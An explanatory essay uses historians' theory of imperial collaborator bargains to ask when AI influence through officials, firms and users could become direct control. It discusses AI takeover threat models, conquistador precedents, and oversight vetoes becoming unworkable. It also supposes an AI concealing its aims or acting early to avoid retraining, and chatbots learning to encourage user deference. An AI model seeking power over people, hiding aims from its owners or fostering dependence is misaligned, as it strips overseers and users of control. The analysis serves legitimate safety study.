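# When indirect AI influence through human institutions would turn into direct control

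## What is a collaborator bargain, and why did empires rely on them?

A collaborator bargain is an arrangement in which local people serve an outside power's aims in return for benefits they could not easily get otherwise. The idea comes from historians of the British Empire, who asked how a few thousand foreigners could dominate societies of many millions. Much of their answer was that local chiefs, princes, ministers and merchants did most of what this required, for their own reasons. They also explained many annexations as the result of these bargains failing. In this usage, "collaborator" carries no moral judgement and covers both a prince who signs a treaty to save a throne and a clerk who needs the salary.

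AI systems can also influence decisions through officials, firms and users who depend on them, so the history of empires may help us judge when that influence would become more direct. Nobody appears to have applied the theory to AI by name, so any lessons for AI are inferred by analogy.

The *dominant party* is the side that exerts influence through others, which in the historical cases is an empire. An *intermediary* is a person or institution that the dominant party acts through, such as a chief, a minister or a trading firm. *Informal influence* is the power to shape decisions that others still formally make and could formally refuse. *Direct control* means making and carrying out decisions without needing an intermediary's consent or work, whether or not the law recognises that control.

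Historians define formal empire by legal sovereignty, which is not quite the same as direct control. Across much of colonial Africa, European states held sovereignty but governed through chiefs. In Egypt after 1882, Britain took charge of the country's defence and debts while an Egyptian ruler nominally stayed on the throne.

### Formal and informal empire

The theory grew out of *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), by the Cambridge historians Gallagher and Robinson. Earlier writers had split the nineteenth century into a free-trade period, when Britain supposedly lost interest in empire, and a burst of imperialism after about 1880. They based this division on counting colonies, which Gallagher and Robinson compared to judging icebergs by the part above the water.

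Britain kept adding colonies even in its supposed age of indifference to empire. Between 1841 and 1851, it occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places. Much of its power also lay outside the colonies. As late as 1913, less than half of Britain's nearly £4 billion of foreign investment was inside the empire. In southern Africa, Britain made no formal claim to the Boer republics between 1852 and 1877, yet it dominated them because they depended on British ports. It maintained this informal supremacy partly through formal annexation, taking Natal and shutting the republics out of other harbours on the Indian Ocean to keep them dependent.

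Gallagher and Robinson concluded that formal and informal empire differ in degree and have no difference of fundamental nature. The political tie could be anything from a vague paramountcy to outright possession, and a region could slide along that scale in either direction: India went from informal to formal association with Britain and then, after the Second World War, back again. British policy throughout was to extend control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". Where a region sat on the scale depended, they thought, on six things:

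- how much the territory was worth economically;
- how strong its political institutions were;
- how willing its rulers were to work with Britain on trade or strategy;
- whether the local society could go through economic change without outsiders running it;
- how far politics at home and abroad permitted Britain to intervene;
- how much room other European powers left Britain to act.

Half of this list describes the society the empire was dealing with. An empire with the same ambitions and the same navy could sign a trade treaty in one place and take a colony in another, because the rulers in the first place were stronger, more willing to cooperate, or better able to keep order while their economies changed.

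Britain preferred informal means mostly to avoid the burdens of direct rule. When missionaries in Nyasaland wanted help in 1888, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused because he thought Britain would be "risking tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". In the mid-1880s, British diplomats recognised other powers' claims in Africa in exchange for guarantees of free trade, which left foreign governments to pay for ruling while British merchants kept their access. In China, after the Taiping Rebellion had shaken the government in Peking, Britain worked to prop it up. British officials saw the government's weakness as an embarrassment rather than a chance to extract more concessions.

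Many historians have objected to the idea of informal empire. *Informal Empire* (Attard 2022) traces the term to the economic historian Charles Fay, who coined it in the 1930s with Argentina in mind, and reviews the debate since. D. C. M. Platt disputed the evidence that mid-Victorian governments had any such policy. Martin Lynn, writing on West Africa, objected to the concept itself because it was unclear how far informal imperialism amounted to imperialism in any real sense. Anthony Hopkins concluded that the concept had become indispensable to historians but was of limited use.

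Lynn mainly questions whether influence should be called empire. That does little to weaken the narrower claim that influence and rule are substitutes, and that the choice between them depends on local conditions. Platt's objection is a more serious problem for reading "informally if possible" as a settled plan. It is safer to read the phrase as a description of what British governments tended to do.

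Sutton (2025), in *Revisiting Approaches to British Imperialism*, makes a different objection, that Gallagher and Robinson's approach, especially in their later work on Africa, explains expansion by the judgements of a small group of officials but never explains why a society would produce officials with imperial aims. This objection seems right. The theory can help explain what form domination takes once somebody wants to dominate, but anyone who borrows it needs a separate explanation of the dominant party's aims.

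### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Rulers' readiness to collaborate is only one of the six items in the 1953 article. Robinson made it the centre of a theory in his 1972 essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism: Sketch for a Theory of Collaboration". Attard sees collaboration as the complementary concept that made both kinds of empire workable. In a fuller account, *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues read Robinson as arguing that local partners helped to create empires, then to preserve them, and eventually to dissolve them. He wanted a single explanation for both how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed the varied societies of Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave.

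Empires relied on collaborators partly because they had too few officials of their own. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, counted administrators in the British, French and Belgian colonies of Africa. In the late 1930s, at the height of European empire there, barely 3,000 of them ruled nearly 90 million people, or roughly one for every 30,000. No official working alone could assess taxes, settle land disputes and keep the peace among that many people, and European governments were unwilling to pay for many more officials.

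Even with more staff, empires would have needed intermediaries, who understood local politics and revenue systems when newcomers did not. Intermediaries also had some standing with the people they governed. Richens quotes the historian Karen Fields, who called the legitimacy of chiefs "the best available makeshift" for a colonial state "born illegitimate" and always short of money. Where administrators found no chief, they often created one, but this worked only if the arrangement made sense to the community. A 1935 report from Sierra Leone describes officers who had to trace a people's history before reorganising its government, and then set up an authority that the people would "accept and obey now".

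The intermediary supplied labour and knowledge, and lent the empire the right to be obeyed. What the intermediary got in return varied a lot. In Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, the ruler (the Nizam) wanted soldiers. Bührer's study of the British diplomats at his court from about 1779 shows that the Nizam's side first saw them as potential clients, or at best as auxiliaries, and that they had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic custom to get a hearing. The Nizam would work with them only if they provided troops for him to use against his Indian enemies. In Hyderabad, the system of stationing British troops with allied princes began at the ruler's request, although historians have often credited the system to the imperial vision of a governor-general, Richard Wellesley.

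Elsewhere collaborators received an office, a salary, or help in a local rivalry. Many of these bargains were also backed by a threat. *Patrons, Clients, and Empire* (Newbury, 2003) compares traditional rulers' relations with Europeans from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, and its publisher's summary lists the risk of deposition alongside the dynastic and economic advantages of accepting European over-rule. Bührer and colleagues add that colonial governments usually turned to violence when cooperation failed, and that European agents often extracted declarations of consent by force because they wanted to look legitimate. "Bargain" therefore means only that each side did better by dealing than by refusing, and one side had often deliberately made refusal much worse for the other.

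Intermediaries were the weaker side, but they kept some power because the empire needed them and so had reason not to push them too far. If the empire has nobody else who can collect the tax, the person who collects it can delay, misreport, or ask for more. Bührer and colleagues find that even in very unequal relationships, the weakness of the colonial state left local agents some freedom to act, and that only extreme situations reduced them to stooges.

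In Iraq, for example, the British made Faisal, a prince from Mecca who had never set foot in the country, its first king in 1921. They expected his descent from the Prophet to give him authority and his lack of a local power base to keep him dependent on British advice. Myriam Yakoubi describes in the same volume how Faisal used his position as an intermediary to build up his own power, until the smooth cooperation the British had counted on became a struggle.

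Chiefs in Africa used a quieter method, which was to dispute what counted as custom. Colonial officials had agreed to govern by custom, but they were at a disadvantage in arguments over what it was. Richens quotes an official in Ghana who complained that the manufacture of new traditions had risen to "the status of a rural industry". British attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land ran into the same difficulty and largely failed.

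An intermediary's power came from two sources that were in tension. In German Cameroon, according to Ulrike Schaper, chiefs needed both authorisation from the colonial government and their own local networks, and both the Germans and the chiefs' own people often doubted their loyalty. A chief who did everything the Germans asked would presumably lose the local following that made him useful to them. The Germans made the chiefs' position harder by treating leaders with very different roles as if each headed a centralised society, which put their standing with their own people in question.

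The terms of the bargain kept changing as each side's need for the other changed. In Hyderabad, they shifted in favour of the British. Once the Nizam depended on British troops, the British turned this military service into a means of indirect rule, and the treaties of 1798 and 1800 made the state a subordinate partner. In colonial Sudan, the terms shifted in favour of the Sudanese, as relations between British and Sudanese education officials went from a discriminatory hierarchy in the 1920s to something closer to equality by the 1950s.

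Removing intermediaries could also harm the empire. From the late nineteenth century, colonial bureaucracy replaced chiefs and similar partners. Bührer and colleagues count this among the main causes of decolonisation, because the colonial state lost touch with its subjects. On this account, a dominant party that takes over an intermediary's job can lose something that only the intermediary could provide.

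### Objections to the theory

The most common objection is to the word "collaboration" itself. Robinson may have meant it neutrally, but French and German readers think of people who worked with Nazi occupiers, and in former colonies the term suggests treason to a nation that often did not yet exist. It also implies that collaboration and resistance are opposites. Bührer and colleagues prefer "cooperation" for most cases, though they admit that it sounds too friendly and that no version of it fits slavery. They reserve "collaboration" for people who voluntarily served an empire, knowing that it would damage or destroy the order they came from. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, who entered British service in Bengal in the 1770s and described in detail how East India Company officials were draining the province of its wealth.

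According to the publisher's summary of the book, Newbury rejects "collaboration" as an explanation and looks instead to hierarchies that existed before the Europeans arrived, in which patrons protected and rewarded clients. Europeans fitted themselves into those hierarchies. This model fits early Hyderabad very well, where the British began as the clients. Bührer and colleagues respond that it covers only unequal and pre-modern relationships, which leaves out a good deal of later colonial history. The two views are closer than their terms suggest, since patrons and clients also exchange things. Newbury's account is a reminder that the dominant party rarely designs the bargain from nothing and instead takes over roles that people already understand.

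A more damaging criticism is that loyalties were more mixed than in Robinson's picture of two blocs, colonisers and colonised, with a few elites carrying messages between them. In sixteenth-century Yucatán, Don Pablo Paxbolon held a Spanish office and captured fugitives from beyond the frontier for the colonial authorities, while running a contraband trade with the groups that Spain had failed to subdue. On Martinique during the Napoleonic Wars, the French governor in effect worked for the local planters, who rewarded him for ignoring orders from Paris and whose real loyalty was to Britain.

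Bührer and colleagues call Robinson's conception "rather binary" and too focused on high politics, but they think it can be repaired, partly because Robinson also described collaborative systems as fields in which European and local elements mixed. Anyone using the theory therefore needs to ask which locals gain from a bargain. Exploitation and cooperation often went on at the same time and affected different social classes, so an arrangement could suit a chief while ruining the people who paid the chief's taxes.

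Another objection is that the theory is close to a truism, since every government, including an empire, needs help from some of the people it governs. Bührer and colleagues partly concede this, but reply that most historians before Robinson had ignored it. That is a fair defence of Robinson but a weak one of the theory. A better defence is that the theory can be used to predict when that help will stop being enough, and those predictions could turn out false.

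### What could end a bargain

Gallagher and Robinson thought Britain considered formal empire only where informal means had failed to secure its interests. They describe two ways these means could fail. Local people could resist, as in Egypt, where a revolt against foreign financial control preceded the British occupation of 1882. Intermediaries could also stop being able to do their job, because local governments outside the regions settled by Europeans tended to "wear out" under the strain of changes brought by trade and investment. Where neither happened, informal influence could last for a very long time, as in much of Latin America, where the classes who lived off foreign trade defended it in local politics.

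They also put a lot of weight on rival powers, whose arrival in tropical Africa helped push Britain into annexations it had avoided for years. A rival leaves the dominant party less time to repair a broken bargain, even if the rival did not break it.

A third possible cause of breakdown, missing from their six factors, is that direct action becomes cheap. This is an inference from Robinson's starting point, and he may not have drawn it himself. Empires dealt with chiefs and princes largely because they could not staff a government themselves. A dominant party that could get administrators for almost nothing would no longer have that reason to bargain. It might still want the chiefs for their legitimacy, but they would have less bargaining power.

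## Who plays which part when the influence comes from an AI system?

In the imperial cases, it was usually clear who the outsider was. The Nizam of Hyderabad knew he was dealing with the British, and the British mostly knew what they wanted from him. When an AI system influences an official's decisions, the aims behind that influence might belong to the system, to the people who command it, or to nobody. Matching the imperial roles to AI therefore requires inference, and the theory of collaboration fits some cases much better than others.

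### Three cases

If an AI system pursues aims of its own that its developers did not intend, the dominant party is the system, or a group of copies working together. Its intermediaries are the officials, firms and users who act on its output. The company that built it is also an intermediary, since the system needs that company's computers and its permission to keep running. This is loosely a bargain, because people get useful work and the system gets access or influence in return. But the Nizam could insist on more soldiers because he knew the British wanted something from him. An official who thinks of the system as a tool does not know there is another party to bargain with, and is more like a prince whose trusted adviser is secretly paid by a foreign power.

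A company or government can also use AI to pursue its own ends. The people in command are then the dominant party, and the AI system is their instrument. "Bargain" fits this case best, and often literally, because there is a contract. A public agency gets cheap processing, and its supplier gets fees, data and some say in how the agency works. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes this kind of position using the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which is the capacity to shape the framework in which others act rather than to influence particular decisions. In AI, structural power comes from control of finance, cloud platforms, supply chains, standards and the like, and a country can adopt AI widely without controlling any of them. Such a country is in much the same position as the Boer republics when they depended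 on British ports.

Governments can also use AI to do without intermediaries. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, so a ruler who once had to keep thousands of informers loyal may need far fewer of them. At the extreme, a small group could use AI systems to seize a state.

The remaining possibility is that many systems, each doing a narrow job for a different owner, change how a society works without anybody intending it, which is the worry behind the phrase "gradual disempowerment". No party dominates in this case. Users and suppliers make many small bargains, each of which may suit both sides, and "dependence" is a better word for the combined result. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve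 them. On that definition, enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. The nearest imperial parallel is the local governments that wore out under the strain of foreign trade, although Britain stood ready to step in there. Robinson's theory can help explain why each user goes along with such a change, but in this case there is no decision to take over for it to explain.

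These cases could look identical to officials inside an office, but they need quite different remedies. If a system has acquired aims of its own, officials who discover this can ask its owner for help, which the owner has every reason to give, but asking is pointless when the owner is the dominant party.

### From advice to direct control

An AI system's hold over an office can be placed on a scale of four steps. Take a public agency that decides claims for disability benefit:

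1. *The system advises.* A caseworker reads the claim, asks the system for its assessment, and then writes the decision.
2. *Its advice becomes the default.* The system drafts a decision on every claim. The caseworker can change the draft, but must give written reasons and will fall behind colleagues who accept what they get.
3. *It acts subject to a human veto.* The system grants and refuses claims and starts and stops payments. A supervisor sees a list of its decisions and has ten days to reverse any of them.
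4. *It acts with no workable veto.* The supervisor still has the legal power to reverse decisions. But the agency has let its caseworkers go, the list runs to thousands of claims a day, and nobody could make the payments if the supervisor switched the system off.

Direct control begins at the last step, when the supervisor's veto stops working. Until then, the system still needs the supervisor's consent, even if that consent is silent. Afterwards it needs neither that consent nor the caseworkers' labour, though the law may look exactly as it did before, just as Egypt kept its ruler on the throne after the British occupation began in 1882.

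The steps measure how hard it would be for people to refuse, not how much the system changes their decisions. A default that tired caseworkers accept 99 times in 100 may affect more people than an automatic system with an alert supervisor. The default still counts as informal influence because the caseworkers could start refusing it at any time.

Whether a veto is workable depends on facts about the office that its rulebook may not record. Chin and colleagues describe staying in control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and add that whoever runs the loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A supervisor therefore has to notice a bad decision, know enough to judge it, and be able to pay the claimant anyway, and to do this as often as bad decisions occur. If any part of this fails, the supervisor still has a formal veto but not a workable one. The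 agency could lose its workable veto without anyone deciding that it should, for example when its last experienced assessor retires.

The scale does not show who gains the control that the caseworkers lose. If ministers set the system's rules and can change them at will, then ministers have gained direct control over claims, and the system carries out their decisions. If only the supplier can change the rules, the supplier has gained that control. Direct control of one agency is also not direct control of a country. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A parliament could still abolish the benefit, or pay for an office that processes claims on paper.

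An AI system that has read every past claim may need little of the caseworkers' knowledge. It is more likely to need their authority, because claimants and courts expect a named official to answer for a refusal. It could therefore take over most of an office's work and still depend on the staff, much as a colonial treasury with its own tax tables still needed a chief to collect the tax.

### Why an AI system might want power over people

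An AI system with aims of its own may not need human intermediaries. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. *Power-to* is the ability to do a broad range of things. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all try to get them. That argument is about power-to, but only power-over always leaves someone else with less power. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. AI systems becoming powerful therefore doesn't imply that people become powerless, and an argument that moves straight from one to the other confuses power-to with power-over.

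Bales then gives two reasons a system might seek power over people anyway. Their labour could serve its goals, and if left free they might shut it down or build a competitor. Empires had very similar reasons for wanting power over local rulers.

Both reasons apply only within a range of ability that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not get power over people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their work and face little risk from their anger. The zone might not exist, because every system capable of dominating people might already be too capable to need them. It might also be wide, because a system strong enough to seize power could still be bad at some of the work that people do. If the imperial comparison holds, collaborator bargains would occur in this zone.

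An AI system above the zone would no longer need people, so it would have no obvious reason to govern them as an annexing power would. It might leave them alone, or it might take resources they need to live. Bales treats taking resources as a separate route to disempowerment, one that requires no control over anybody's actions. Settlers in Australia, who mainly wanted the land, would be a closer precedent for this than the British in Hyderabad.

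Inside the zone, a system would have to choose between force and trade. Bales doubts that force would always be the better choice. War damages even the victor, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and in a world of several competing systems they could ally with some against the others. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many routes, and that without it, it is much less clear whether seeking power would be worthwhile. But even trade might give a system power over people. Bales notes that critics of the World Bank's and IMF's founding arrangements, and of China's Belt and Road lending, argue that economic institutions can be ways to wield power over others.

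Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In the benefits agency, each of these would affect different people. The caseworkers might be dominated even if the system made their jobs easier. On one view that Bales considers, power over people is not domination if they benefit from it, whatever its holder intended. Bales prefers a stricter view, on which an incidental benefit may outweigh the harm of domination but does not remove it. Most imperial collaborators would count as dominated on the stricter view, since empires rarely paid them out of kindness. Incapacitation would fall on the claimants, who had no part in the bargain, much as taxes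 fell on a chief's subjects. Disenfranchisement would involve far more than one agency. Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions about AI, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative and leave the matter unsettled.

### The conquistador argument

The best-known use of colonial history in debates about AI takeover concerns conquest. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that an AI system would not need godlike technology, or more strength than the rest of the world combined, to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.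 Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, and Kokotajlo attributed the rest of their success to diplomatic and strategic cunning learned from earlier conquests.

Much of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas worked through intermediaries. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him. After a revolt drove the Spaniards out, Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, whose peoples the Spanish later betrayed. Pizarro also ruled through a captive emperor, and the Spanish then installed puppet rulers. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. He imagined a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow become the real rulers.

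Readers objected that disease accounted for most of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox killed much of the population, and in Peru it helped to set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo had written down forecasts before reading one of these books and then scored them. Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. This is a fair reply to the claim that disease explains everything, but it is weaker support for the original argument because it rests on one reader's judgement of a nineteenth-century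 narrative history.

A more interesting objection concerns the role of local allies. *Myths of military revolution*, an article in the European Journal of International Relations, finds that the military innovations usually credited for European expansion were absent from European expeditions overseas. It argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded because they could win local support, and especially because they deferred to powerful non-Western states. Kokotajlo's account already gives allies a large role, but it gives deference a smaller one. The emphasis on deference suggests that many Europeans gained entry by accepting a subordinate place, as the British first did in Hyderabad.

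Some of Kokotajlo's readers questioned whether "conquest" was the right word. One argued that it projects the European dominance of 1890 back onto the sixteenth century, although few people in 1800 would have predicted that dominance. Another said that the Spanish at first left most native power structures in place, worked through local elites, and reused existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and that they took more direct control only much later. Kokotajlo answered that the Spanish enslaved many people and destroyed their temples, which was enough like conquest for the comparison with AI.

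Both sides have a point, because people can lose the power to throw out an invader long before the invader governs them directly. The victory of 1521 and the slow arrival of direct rule may therefore be evidence about different questions. The conquistadors are decent evidence that a small party can gain great influence through intermediaries, but poor evidence about how often such influence turns into direct control, since Kokotajlo picked three striking successes. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

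A January 2026 survey of historical analogies for superintelligence has the same problem. It adds cases from the Norman knights to the Bolsheviks, and the most useful one here is the East India Company, a trading firm that acquired an army, collected taxes and gradually came to govern. Because the survey collects precedents that ended in serious harm, it can show that a trading relationship sometimes turns into rule, but not how often.

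A separate strand of the debate uses colonial history to criticise the companies and states behind AI. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) reports concern in Africa and Latin America that AI will repeat colonial patterns of extraction and dependency. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) looks at Hawaii, where planters replaced the kingdom's constitutional framework with Anglo-American institutions, restricted the vote by property and income, and wrote commercial laws that favoured foreign investors. Officially, these reforms were neutral modernisation, and the article draws a parallel with the spread of AI rules modelled on Europe's. The dominant party in this strand is always human, which makes the comparison with empire much more plausible.

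### Where the comparison with empire breaks down

Humans build, own and can retrain the AI systems that influence them, whereas no colony could rewrite the aims of the Colonial Office. This difference favours keeping AI influence informal, because an owner who discovers an unwanted aim can try to remove it from every copy at once. How much this helps depends heavily on who the dominant party is. A benefits agency that rents a system cannot retrain it, and if the owner is the dominant party, retraining is one of the owner's tools. If a system has its own aims, the prospect of retraining is also a threat of the kind Bales describes, which gives the system a reason to conceal those aims or act early.

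AI systems also do not need a distant homeland to supply staff. A developer can run another copy of a model for the cost of the computing, which removes much of the staff shortage behind colonial bargains and makes direct control more likely. A homeland also restrained empires, because ministers there could decide that a territory was not worth the expense, and it gave officials somewhere to withdraw to. However, copies run in data centres that people power and repair, so AI systems would depend on the people they sought to control.

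An AI system's goals may give it little reason to rule. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, without limit, with one that aims only to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The adviser would have little reason to care about the shape of civilisation. Narrow goals like this are a reason to expect informal influence rather than direct control, but a weaker one than it first appears. Bales allows that seizing control might serve even a narrow goal if it were easy enough, and that the combined effects of many systems with narrow goals might disempower people. Imperial history gives another reason for doubt, since Britain annexed territories despite its reluctance to rule.

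Finally, events could move much faster than in any empire. Hyderabad took about twenty years to become dependent on the British. The Incas, by Kokotajlo's account, had still heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs a decade later. A supplier can change the terms of an office's dependence with one software update, which leaves officials little time to notice a pattern, share what they have seen and renegotiate. Speed could also help officials, since an owner can withdraw a faulty system in an afternoon. But an agency that dismissed its caseworkers last year could not decide tomorrow's claims without the system, because retraining people takes longer than that.

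## How far do officials, firms and users already depend on AI systems?

Caseworkers in a benefits office may use an AI system a lot but still make up their own minds. They may defer to it, accepting its answers without much checking, although they could still do the work themselves. They lose most of their power to refuse it only if the office depends on it, meaning that payments would stop if somebody switched the system off.

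*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes judging dependence by whether people could in practice take back what they have delegated. An office with a fallback system, experienced staff and a rehearsed procedure for switching over would pass this test even if it used AI all day. Figures on how often people use AI are therefore a poor measure of dependence.

### Officials

The evidence is weakest for officials. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, reports that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. This saves politicians time and gives them a fluent draft. It also gives the AI some influence over wording and perhaps emphasis, but politicians can rewrite the draft or ask an aide for another one. They may defer to the AI somewhat, but it is hard to see this as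 dependence when politicians were writing speeches without AI a few years ago.

The same study gives weak evidence about deference. A chart in a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows that about 3% of conversations on legal and government matters had the potential to undermine the user's judgement, compared with about 1.2% in business and finance. But the study covers consumer accounts, where a tenant asking about an eviction notice would presumably count in the same category as an official drafting a regulation. Researchers would need records from inside government offices, such as how often staff change a draft decision, to find out whether caseworkers defer to AI. They would also need to know what happened to claims when the system was down to find out whether an office depends on it.

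Stronger claims about officials' dependence on AI are mostly forecasts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect politicians to turn increasingly to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law is. They say governments would want AI administrators because these can work continuously, may cost less than officials in the long run, and, if successfully controlled, do not build up power bases of their own the way Faisal did in Iraq. A minister who replaces officials with AI may be glad not to have to bargain with them, but will have to bargain with the system's supplier instead.

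### Firms

Firms get cheap labour from AI, especially for writing software. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development and about 26% business and finance, with some counted in more than one category. Almost none of the software conversations showed any potential to undermine the user's judgement, partly because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations before rating the rest. A company could be unable to ship a product without AI even if each of its thousands of conversations looked harmless.

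The study is itself an example of an AI laboratory depending on AI. One version of Claude screened 1.5 million conversations, and another rated those that remained and summarized what it found. Human readers could not have covered that many, and the researchers had designed the method so that nobody would need to read people's private conversations. Claude's ratings therefore had a large effect on what counted as harmful influence by Claude, though the researchers compared them with human ratings on a smaller set. Relying on AI while checking some of its work is probably common wherever AI works on a scale that people cannot match.

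Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push firms to rely more on AI, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster. They add that firms have less reason to train people for tasks they expect AI to take over. This weaker incentive to train people seems the most important for dependence, because a firm could run out of people able to do a job before AI has learned to do it. But these are arguments about incentives, and the paper has no data on how much firms have already delegated.

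Firms depend on particular suppliers as well as on AI in general. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sold businesses access to the version of its GPT-4o model that ChatGPT was then using, and withdrew that access in February 2026. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of that version, and the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dated from November 2024. Businesses that had built products around the later version could no longer use it, though they could switch to another model.

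AI suppliers depend on suppliers of their own, including chip makers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that as AI agents do more work, a country's power will depend on how many advanced chips it has to run them, and they describe Taiwan as central to making those chips. A firm's deal with its AI supplier therefore depends on other deals in which the firm has no part.

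### Users: 1.5 million conversations

Dependence on AI has been measured best among users. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it.

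They looked for three kinds of potential distortion: of beliefs, of value judgements and of actions. A severe case of the second would be a user who says that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. They also looked for four conditions that might make distortion more likely. Anthropic's summary gives roughly these rates:

| What the ratings looked for | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
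| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI to function | 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. Problems were much more common when people discussed their private lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment.

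Some of these users acted as intermediaries between Claude and other people. They asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges. The recipient may not have known where the words came from. Some users later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in about 2 of every 10,000. They regard these figures as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

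Anthropic stresses that people usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance, "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged. That description serves Anthropic's interests by putting much of the responsibility on its customers, but the feedback data give it some support. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted against their values, but stayed favourable when they had acted on false beliefs. Because companies use such ratings in training, a system can learn to encourage deference without anybody intending it.

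The severe rates are less certain than they look in the table. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate distortion of beliefs was about five times as common as severe. So a slight tendency to rate moderate cases as severe could explain much of the severe count. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know whether this reflects changes in the models, in the users, or in who chose to give feedback.

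For collaborator theory, the study is good evidence of deference but poor evidence of dependence, because it can detect reliance only when users reveal it within a single conversation, for example by saying that they cannot get through the day without Claude. It would miss someone who can no longer do their job without Claude but does not say so.

### Users: the campaign to keep GPT-4o

People's dependence on an AI system becomes clearer when a company takes it away. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming,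 and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI ended the reprieve after six months, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. This time, OpenAI went ahead despite users' objections. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions of the model.

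In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, campaigners were still asking the company to publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let others run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). One supporter compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI would not have had to reveal how it trained the model or keep running it.

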